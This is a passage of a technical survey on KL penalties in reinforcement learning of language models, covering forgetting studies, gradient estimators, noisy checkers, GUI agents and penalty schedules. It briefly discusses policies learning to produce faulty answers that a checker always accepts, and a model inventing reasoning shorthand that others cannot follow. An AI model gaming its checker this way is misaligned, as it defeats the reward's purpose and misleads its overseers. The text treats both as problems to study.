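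Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested power sampling, the method with which Karan and Du had recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. In the new study, it recovered 18% to 27% on MATH500 for three pairs of models and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Part of the difference arises because Karan and Du measured the gain from ordinary sampling, whereas the new study measured it from the base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Measured from low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's figure falls to about 61%. Power sampling also left more of the long AIME answers unfinished or repetitive. Sharpening the base model's distribution may therefore explain much of the gain on easier problems but less on harder ones.

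With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6%, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had gained no coverage by the sampling standard, although its choices helped a more varied policy. The team says this does not prove that training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

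### Whether more samples would have been enough

With unlimited samples, the base model would eventually produce any solution, because every finite answer is in its support. Yuan and colleagues make this point to justify stopping at about 1,000 attempts. A sceptic can still object to all these experiments that the base model would have found the solutions with more samples. Unless the number of samples is limited, this objection cannot be tested, and it would apply equally to a model that generated text at random.

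The sceptic's reply can be tested once it specifies a number of samples, and a natural choice is the number used in training. Sun's training run sampled about 420,000 programs before the breakthrough, or nearly 570 per training problem. The starting model had 128 attempts per test problem, and all 12,800 of its programs failed, so with 95% confidence its average success rate was below about 0.023%. At a rate just under that limit, 420,000 samples would have contained nearly 100 correct programs. The published test therefore does not rule out the sceptic's reply for the number of samples used in training. The failed GRPO run without a warm-up is evidence against the reply, because that run also kept sampling from a policy close to the starting model and learned nothing.

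Base models need more samples to find solutions that depend on many decisions. If a solution depends on six decisions and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently, it succeeds once in a million attempts. A policy that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 53% of attempts. The base model can produce the same solution, but a user would need about a million samples and a way to recognise the correct one. A checker can recognise a correct Manufactoria program, but the extra samples are of little use for an open question with no checker.

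KL divergence offers a test that needs no extra samples from the base model. For a policy q that always answers a problem correctly, the earlier formula KL(q, π_ref) = KL(q, f) + ln(1/p) implies

$$p \ge e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q,\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where π_ref is the base model and p is its success rate. If the trained policy is only 7 nats away, the base model must succeed at least once in about 1,100 attempts, and the sceptic is right at that budget. A large divergence settles nothing, because it may come from changes of style.

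## How close a model stays to its base without a penalty

Setting β to zero removes the only term in the objective that measures distance from the base model, but the policy may not move far from it. Researchers have tested how close it stays mainly by measuring forgetting, the loss of existing abilities while a model learns a new task.

### Forgetting under two kinds of training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In a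 fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

The balance between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops in the old scores. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less. On a measure of how similarly two models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against its base, and the model trained by imitation scored 0.56.

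Qwen was trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Both write differently from Qwen, so imitating them required a large change of style as well as a new skill. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which model supplied the answers.

### KL distance as a predictor

Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, KL(π₀, π) best predicted forgetting under either method. This is the divergence of the trained policy π from the base model π₀, averaged over prompts from the new task. The KL penalty uses the opposite order, KL(π, π₀), and the order matters most when the trained policy stops giving answers that the base model gave. Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time and training changes only this success rate. As the rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, KL(π, π₀) rises from 1.54 to 1.60 nats, while KL(π₀, π) rises from 3.19 to 5.03 nats.

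The search required far more runs than were practical with a language model, so the team used a toy task. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so each image has five correct answers. The team trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, continued with digits alone, and measured the fall in accuracy on clothes. A curve based on KL(π₀, π) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The version of KL used in the penalty reached 0.93, and no measure of change in the weights or internal activity exceeded 0.58. Training the network to imitate two different sets of labels produced different amounts of forgetting at the same accuracy, but the results for both, and for GRPO, fell on a single curve when plotted against KL distance. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

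Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles, then measured the average drop on other tasks. The table gives this drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with KL(π₀, π) in brackets. The GRPO runs used a KL penalty of 0.05.

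| Model and new task | Imitating its own correct answers | Imitating a 70B model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

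KL distance separates reinforcement learning from imitation well, but it does not determine how much a model forgets. GRPO moved the model least and caused the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of imitation, the one with the larger KL distance caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. Llama moved further when it learned Countdown with GRPO than when it imitated its own MMLU answers, yet it forgot nothing with GRPO and lost 35 points with imitation. Across all runs, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52.

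Chen and colleagues then repeated the GRPO runs with β = 0. The balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. This means the penalty was not the main reason reinforcement learning preserved old abilities, at least in these runs.

### Training on the policy's own samples

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Each reinforcement learning update reweights answers that are already likely under the policy, while imitation may use answers that the base model would rarely have written.

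In the earlier example with two correct solutions, the base model used algebra with probability 0.3 and geometry with probability 0.1. A policy that imitates a geometry-only teacher, and so always uses geometry, is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats from the base model, using the same KL divergence as the penalty. A policy that is always correct but keeps the base model's 3:1 ratio of algebra to geometry is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats away.

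GRPO differs from imitation in another way too, because it lowers the probability of failed answers. To separate the two differences, the team compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of answers | Uses failed answers | Ignores failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Fixed set from other models | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the policy and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small KL distance from the base model. SimPO, which is trained to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Whether the answers came from the policy therefore mattered much more than whether training used incorrect answers.

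For a stricter test in the toy task, the team calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the base network for each image, which is the filtered model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from that distribution caused even less forgetting than GRPO. In this task, a model could therefore learn from a fixed set of labels without much forgetting, provided the labels came from that distribution.

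Chen's language models still forgot a great deal when they were trained to imitate their own correct answers, even though this training also had the filtered model as its target. A likely reason is that the team drew only five answers per question and trained on the correct ones twice. A large network can learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they were drawn from. 1–0 Reinforce avoids this by drawing new answers throughout training. Chen and colleagues found that drawing new answers at the start of each pass over the data was enough to remove most or all of the forgetting.

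### What the theorem assumes

*RL's Razor* also states a theorem that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π, π₀) among those the model can represent. The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the current policy to keep only its correct answers and fitting the model to the filtered distribution.

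The theorem assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and that this family includes an always-correct policy. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total over all of training. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the exponential-family condition, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

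The theorem has another problem, even for simple models. It assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability. Such a policy will sometimes be wrong, so the family cannot include one that is always correct. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

The condition on errors is harder to repair. An exact fit would reach the filtered distribution at once, whereas a gradient update takes one small step towards it. With plain gradient ascent on the two-solution example, the shortfall at each step shrinks only in inverse proportion to training time, so the total shortfall grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the policy drifts towards the algebraic solution alone. It ends up 1.20 nats from the base model, above the minimum of 0.92 but well below the geometry imitator's 2.30. The calculation supports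 the weaker claim that training on a model's own samples tends to find a solution near the base model, though not necessarily the nearest one.

### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence, using either imitation or GRPO. After the last task, the model trained by imitation averaged 54.0% across all seven, and its scores had fallen by an average of 10.4 points from their best. The model trained with GRPO averaged 60.0%, and its scores had fallen by an average of 2.3 points. The comparison somewhat favours GRPO because the learning rate for imitation was ten times as high.

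According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's team attributes reduced forgetting to learning from negative examples. The four-way comparison counts against that explanation, as does a similar test by Chen and colleagues, in which a simple policy-gradient method that ignores failures caused little or no forgetting on MMLU and Countdown. On IFEval, however, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 7.7 points with this method, compared with 3.4 with GRPO, and also learned slightly less. Learning from failed answers may therefore help limit forgetting in some cases, even if it is not the main cause.

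Lai and colleagues emphasize the variance of the reward. They define a measure of how strongly an update disturbs the parameters that matter for old tasks. Under their assumptions, the expected disturbance from reinforcement learning equals the expected disturbance from imitation times the reward's variance, plus an error term. For a right-or-wrong reward, the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, which is at most 1/4.

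This does not explain the results for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation and so cancels the factor. In the same study, training with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, caused almost the same amount of forgetting, 2.1 points. Smaller updates also do not necessarily mean less forgetting for the same amount of learning, because training may need more of them. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for imitation, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

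### Cases where the policy drifted

Lai's team normally used a penalty of 0.01. Without it, the average on the seven tasks was almost unchanged, at 59.5%. But training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the team had to restart from earlier checkpoints to finish. The unpenalised model also did badly when it wrote out its reasoning on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. It scored 74.2%, compared with 86.6% for the base model and 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty. When it answered directly, it scored 87.6%, above the base model's 82.2%, so it could evidently still recognise the objects and the damage was in its written reasoning.

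Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on visual reasoning problems with and without a KL penalty. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the unpenalised model improved faster and was ahead at most checkpoints, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks, and its scores fluctuated more during training.

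Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting as the policy moves away from the reference model. The lower general scores are consistent with forgetting, but instability could also explain a falling score on the trained skill, and one comparison cannot distinguish the two causes. Their remedy keeps the penalty but weakens it for correct answers to hard questions. If seven of eight sampled answers are wrong, the correct one gets about 29% of the usual penalty. The resulting model's score rose from 57.8% to 66.2% on MathVista and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU, a general benchmark. Training also included a new penalty on long wrong answers, so these gains cannot be attributed to the weaker KL penalty alone.

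A more selective penalty appears in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its method, CoKL, starts from a way of splitting the distance between two policies. Let p and s be the success rates of the reference model and the policy, and let plus and minus signs mark their distributions over correct and incorrect answers. Then

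$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(p,s) + p\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}},\pi^+) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}},\pi^-)$$

where KL(p, s) is the part due to the change in success rate alone. An ordinary penalty discourages all three kinds of change, including the intended improvement and the loss of wrong answers. CoKL penalises only KL(π⁺_ref, π⁺), the change in proportions among correct answers. In theory its optimum is the filtered model at any positive β.

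The experiments tested the method on Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. On the scale below, 100 is a model's mathematics score before chat training, and 0 is its mathematics score after chat training without a penalty.

| Method in the chat stage | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| KL penalty with the order reversed | 71 | 73 | 45 |
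| Imitating stored correct answers | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The scale does not show how much the unpenalised model forgot. If the 4B model forgot very little without a penalty, even a moderate loss could appear as −340. Still, the ordinary penalty protected mathematics less well than its reversed version at every model size. This is consistent with Shenfeld's toy task, where the distance that the reversed version limits was the best predictor of forgetting. CoKL also learned chat at least as well as training without a penalty.

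Most of CoKL's benefit came from rehearsal. The reference model answers a set of problems before training, and the program stores its correct answers and raises their probability throughout the run. Removing rehearsal from the 1.7B model's training reduced the retained share of mathematics from 75% to 4%. Imitating the stored answers alone worked nearly as well as the full method. The experiment is therefore better evidence for practising old skills during new training than for any particular form of KL penalty.

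### Run length, model and task

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Training without a penalty | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | One pass over one task | Almost none |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama and Qwen2.5, 1B to 8B | Two passes over one task | About the same as with a penalty, except Llama on IFEval |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Seven tasks in sequence | Instability in the last three; much worse POPE score with reasoning |
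| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | A mixture of visual reasoning problems | Lower general scores |
| CoKL baseline | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Chat, after mathematics | Loss of mathematics |

Differences in run length could explain much of the difference in these results. The damage in Lai's and Hong's experiments appeared late, while the most reassuring results come from short runs. Chen's runs had roughly 200 to 300 updates, judging from the dataset and batch sizes and assuming that batch size counts questions, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But how far a model moves also depends on the learning rate. Shenfeld's learning rates were 10 to 50 times DAPO's, so the models could move a long way in a single pass, yet they still forgot little.

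Both vision-language models suffered some damage, but this is weak evidence that such models are more fragile. Lai's unpenalised model also lost 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test without images, when it wrote out its reasoning, and the CoKL models handle only text.

The task probably also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve to its target and left the old one nearly intact, but when the target was farther away, the old curve began to shift too. Chat training in the CoKL experiment could have increased forgetting because it was a large change from mathematics, or because its reward came from a learned model instead of a rule.

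Chen's team trained several models on the same tasks for the same number of passes, and removing the penalty made a clear difference only for the Llama models on IFEval. The effect of removing it can therefore depend on both the model and the task. None of the studies isolated run length as well. A direct test would train one model on one task for 200 updates and for 5,000, with and without a penalty. Run length is a plausible partial explanation, and the evidence that vision-language models are more fragile is weak.

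### The base model conditioned on success

In Korbak's Bayesian reading, the filtered model is the base model conditioned on success. Without a penalty, the objective does not single out this model, so whether a trained model fits the description is an empirical question.

Shenfeld's results are the best evidence that a model trained without a KL penalty can approximate its base model conditioned on success. Conditioning on success at a chemistry task should leave answers to unrelated prompts unchanged, and scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed after training. In the toy experiment, a network trained directly on the conditioned distribution forgot the least, and one trained with GRPO forgot only a little more.

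The reading also predicts that correct answers keep their relative probabilities, but the evidence supports this less well. The CoKL paper includes a small simulated problem with several correct actions, where the researchers could calculate the expected reward exactly and avoid sampling noise. At about 96% correctness, training without a penalty had moved further from the reference proportions than CoKL had, and it covered fewer of the correct actions. Earlier experiments found similar losses. Yue's models lost coverage as training went on, and in GX-Chen's test, most models trained to output either 1 or 2 settled on a single number.

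If training had changed only the success rate, KL(π₀, π) would equal the term KL(p, s) above, which is below 7 nats even for a policy that is right 99.9% of the time. Chen's GRPO models were 35 and 71 nats from their base models on Countdown, despite a KL penalty of 0.05. Most of that distance must come from changes in which correct or incorrect answers the models give, or how they word them. On MMLU, the Qwen model's distance was only 0.4 nats, which is compatible with simple conditioning but does not prove it.

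This interpretation holds at β = 0 only if training comes close to exact optimisation. The network must be able to represent the filtered model, and the updates must preserve the odds between equally good answers, which natural-gradient updates do but plain gradient updates don't. The policy must also keep sampling its rarer correct answers.

Good answers must all receive the same reward. A learned reward, like the one in CoKL's chat stage, rarely gives two answers the same score, so there is no set of successes to condition on. The policy must also not drift in ways unrelated to success, as Lai's model did when its written reasoning deteriorated.

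Passing every forgetting test would not show whether training had produced a restricted predictor of text or an agent that pursues reward, the question that interested Hubinger and colleagues, because either could keep its old skills. A more specific test of the Bayesian reading would sort a model's correct solutions by method before and after training. If the trained model is the base model conditioned on success, each method's share of the correct solutions should stay the same.

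## Why some recipes restored a penalty, late 2025 to 2026

Training on math problems with exact answer checks worked well without a KL penalty, but from late 2025 several teams reported that other kinds of training worked better with one. During 2025, researchers also showed that much of the training code in use did not follow the gradient of the stated penalty, so some earlier comparisons of runs with and without a penalty had tested a different term from the stated one.

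### What the program differentiates

A program estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let u be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. John Schulman described the two usual estimates in a 2020 blog post:

$$K1 = -\ln u, \qquad K3 = u - 1 - \ln u$$

K1 is the plain log-ratio used in early RLHF programs, and K3 is the estimate used in GRPO's loss. Both average to the KL divergence over samples from the current policy, but K3 usually varies less between samples.

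The program can put either estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that lowers the score of the sampled text. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself with respect to the network's weights. The weights affect the average estimate in two ways, because they change its value on each sample and also how often each sample occurs. By the product rule,

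$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla K] + \mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla \ln \pi]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term on the right, and putting it in the reward gives only the second, so an estimate with the correct average can still have the wrong gradient.

With K1, the first term vanishes. The reference model is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇ln π, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln \pi] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

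K1 in the loss has no average effect, whatever the value of β, while K1 in the reward supplies the whole KL gradient. With K3, both the loss term and the reward term contribute. Averaged over the possible next tokens, K3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), which is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

The table illustrates the differences using the earlier two-answer example, in which the reference model gives answer B a probability of 0.2. It shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of B, for two policies that have moved towards B. A positive number means that training pushes the policy back towards the reference model.

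| Estimate and place | Policy gives B 0.5 | Policy gives B 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.05 | −0.38 |

Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the policy further from the reference model. When the policy gives answer B a probability of 0.9, answer A is one-eighth as likely as under the reference model, so K3 is 4.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The penalty therefore lowers A's reward more than B's, and training makes A even less likely.

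### Four configurations in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned one, on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, using fresh samples and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

Putting K1 in the loss made training unstable for Qwen at β = 1 and for Llama at most settings. The K1 term's gradient on each token is β∇ln π, which is equivalent to subtracting β from every token's advantage. This gradient averages to zero over infinitely many samples but adds noise to a finite batch, and the noise grows with β. When Qwen's training stayed stable, the model scored about the same as without a penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages to zero. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

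The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with K1 in the reward, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher, respectively.

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the exact gradient, but a difference in strength could also contribute. At the same β, K3 in the loss pulls more than twice as hard as the exact gradient once the policy has moved far, as the table above shows. Lower values of β gave higher scores in both stable versions, so a weaker pull could account for some of the benefit. The team also tried K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the exact gradient, and this also beat K3 in the loss alone. But it has the same average pull as K1 in the reward, so the result can't distinguish between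 the two explanations.

A run with no penalty did best on another task, predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs. So for fresh samples and a reliable reward, these experiments support computing the gradient correctly if a penalty is used, but they do not show that a penalty helps.

### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek kept K3 in the loss but changed its gradient. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company multiplied each token's K3 by ρ, the ratio of its current to its sampling probability, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. The factor matters even for fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, because its derivative is not zero:

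$$\nabla(\rho\,K3) = \rho\,K3\,\nabla\ln\pi + \rho\,(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi = -\rho \ln u\;\nabla \ln \pi$$

The terms in u cancel, leaving the same log-ratio as when K1 is used in the reward. The change is largest for tokens the policy has made very unlikely. If a token is 1,000 times as probable under the reference model as under the policy, and ρ is 1, the correction reduces the gradient's weight from 999 to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek found that the oversized updates could build up and make training unstable.

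The correction is exact for each token separately, but it omits an early token's effect on the divergence of the text that follows. A penalty in the reward can account for this effect by including the divergence at later tokens in each token's penalty.

Another estimate, K2, avoids the problem without the factor, as long as the samples are fresh. It is half the square of ln u, and its gradient is the same log-ratio times ∇ln π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient.

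K3 is even less suitable for whole answers than for single tokens. If an answer's log-probability is 20 nats lower under the policy than under the reference model, K3 is about 485 million and K2 is 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for this reason to train diffusion language models, which fill in text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

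DeepSeek also found that the strength of the penalty had to vary by domain, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. It trained on reasoning, tool use and general requests in one stage. Rules checked the first two kinds of task, and a language model graded the third against a list of criteria for each prompt. DeepSeek reports no coefficients, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty helped outside mathematics. The same recipe no longer divides rewards by their standard deviation, a step that had at least halved the effective penalty in the original GRPO.

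### Samples from older copies of the policy

Generating answers takes most of the time in a training run. Large runs therefore often use asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers while others update the policy. As a result, an answer may come from a policy many updates older than the one it is used to train.

Penalties had a clearer benefit when Shah's team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles at three levels of delay, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. Adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilised it, but the other two combinations did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics.

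With old samples, none of the four combinations has an exact gradient, so exactness cannot be the whole explanation. It is plausible that the penalty also helps by slowing changes to the policy, which keeps it closer to the earlier copies that generated the samples. If so, limiting the distance from those copies might work just as well, without tying the policy to its base model. *Target Policy Optimization* had found such a limit useful in small models. The asynchronous experiments did not compare this limit with the penalty.

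*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a more selective limit of this kind. For each answer with a below-average reward, the program calculates how much less likely the text has become since sampling, as an average log-ratio per token, and ignores the answer's reward signal if the result exceeds a threshold. It keeps all above-average answers. The old probabilities come from the software that generated the answers, so the check also catches small numerical differences between that software and the training program. DeepSeek found that this stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

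### Checkers that make mistakes

The argument that rule-based rewards need no penalty depends on the rule being right, but tests can miss a bug, and an answer key can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a checker that makes random errors. The model's key quantity, J, is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

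When GRPO normalises the rewards, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without a penalty, the success rate therefore rises towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. In this model, the size of J affects only how fast the rate changes.

The team tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with artificial errors in the reward. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

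| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still learned when the checker rejected 70% of correct answers, but training with a checker slightly worse than chance destroyed its ability. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too short to show whether every checker with a positive J would eventually lead to the same accuracy.

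A KL penalty adds a pull towards the reference model's success rate p. If s is the policy's current success rate, the model becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\, C\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[s(1-s)]^2 - \beta\, s(1-s)\left[\ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

η is the learning rate, and C is a positive number that depends on how concentrated the policy is on particular answers. For any β above zero, the two terms balance at exactly one success rate. That rate lies between p and 100% when the checker is useful, so the penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. If the checker is misleading, the rate lies between zero and p, and the penalty prevents complete failure.

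With a small penalty, however, the success rate can still fall close to zero. When J is negative and β is a thousandth of the strength of the reward term, the success rate settles at about 0.7%. The tilted distribution gives an even lower rate. Under random errors, a correct answer earns J more than a wrong one on average, so the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of success by exp(J/β). If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, J = −0.1 and β = 0.01 leave a success rate of about five in a million. The results differ because the equation uses a plain gradient for the reward and a natural gradient for the penalty, so the reward's effect shrinks faster than the penalty's as the success rate approaches zero.

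Rad and colleagues conclude that a penalty cannot replace a reliable checker. But they ran all their experiments with β = 0, so they did not test the part of the model that concerns the penalty.

The assumption of random errors is also often wrong, because real checkers tend to accept the same faulty answers every time, and a policy can learn to produce them. J may start positive and fall as those answers become more common. If an exploit always passes, a penalty helps only when the reference model rarely produces that exploit.

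### Rewards that recognise only one correct action

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) studied models that operate phones and websites by tapping, typing and scrolling. The training data contain one recorded action for each screen. A user might find a product through the search box or a menu, but only the recorded choice earns a reward. A mismatch can therefore be a mistake or a valid alternative, although a match is reliable evidence of a good action.

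Such a checker has a positive J, because it accepts some correct actions and no wrong ones. Rad's model would predict success without a penalty, but it describes single decisions on screens in the training data. When a person uses the agent, each action determines the next screen, so an agent that has drifted from the recorded behaviour can reach screens it never trained on.

The team expressed this as a lower bound on the chance of completing a task:

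$$\text{success} \ge 1 - H \cdot D \cdot e$$

H is the number of steps, and e is the average chance of an invalid action on the recorded screens. D is the highest ratio, for any screen, of how often the agent visits it to how often it appears in the recordings. For ten steps and e = 2%, the bound is 80% when D = 1 and 40% when D = 3.

Yang and colleagues prove that staying close to a suitable reference model limits D. But the formula for that limit divides by the probability of the rarest recorded screen. With 40,000 distinct screens, ten steps and a distance of only 0.01 nats per screen, the limit would still exceed 50,000. The theorem explains why drift could matter but gives no useful guarantee, so the case for the penalty depends on the experiments.

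Those experiments began with models already fine-tuned on the recorded actions, and these models also served as the reference. Without a penalty, the training reward rose about as much as with one, but entropy fell faster and test performance got worse. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model. AndroidControl scores actions on recorded phone screens, and AndroidWorld requires the agent to complete whole tasks on a working phone system.

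| β | AndroidControl, one attempt | AndroidControl, four attempts | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

The AndroidWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, so the gap between β = 0 and β = 0.001 is only four tasks. The AndroidControl difference, about 24 of 398 examples, is more convincing. The penalty gave similar gains on both tests in a second pair of runs, which started from the model before fine-tuning on the recordings. On recorded websites, however, the single-attempt score was about a point higher without the penalty.

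The team also checked whether scores on recorded screens predicted success on whole tasks. Across checkpoints, the correlation was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. The published p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, which is too few to be confident that the correlations really differ.

A separate change addressed the ambiguous failures by giving mismatches less weight when few of the sampled actions matched the recording, since some of those mismatches were probably valid. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, again a difference of four tasks. The penalty was active in both runs, so the result does not show whether the reweighting could replace it.

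### A penalty that fades during training

Most of these recipes keep β constant, but Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, used a penalty only early in training. Their model translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and can run trial queries before it answers. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, to 0.001 for the next 40, and then to zero.

On the small version of Google's Gemma 4 model, this schedule scored 2.09 points higher than keeping β = 0 throughout training with one answer per question, and 1.96 points higher with a vote among 16 answers. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and accuracy stopped improving after about 40 steps. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model was still learning after step 100.

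This fits NVIDIA's finding that even a very small penalty slows the loss of entropy, and test scores also improved. The gain was only 32 of 1,534 questions, however, and the team compared just one run of each kind. The recipe also included DAPO's higher clipping limit, but the program made only one pass over each batch of samples, so clipping probably had little effect. The run without a penalty may therefore have had no working protection against collapse.

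The schedule shows that a penalty can be useful even if it is later removed. If the penalty mainly preserves variety while the policy is still exploring, removing it later avoids restricting the final policy. Kakkar and colleagues used the same schedule for a 31-billion-parameter model but published no matched run without it. That model started with an entropy of only 0.17, so it had less variety to preserve.

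### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

A model can reach a correct final answer through reasoning that nobody else can use. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which invented an algebraic shorthand to plan its moves in a set of puzzle games. A KL penalty seems a natural way to address this problem.

The paper tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The weaker model was a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, so it was also the reference model for the penalty. In the alternative, tandem training, the policy and the frozen copy write each answer together, switching at random between words. The reward depends on the joint answer, but the policy learns only from the words it wrote.

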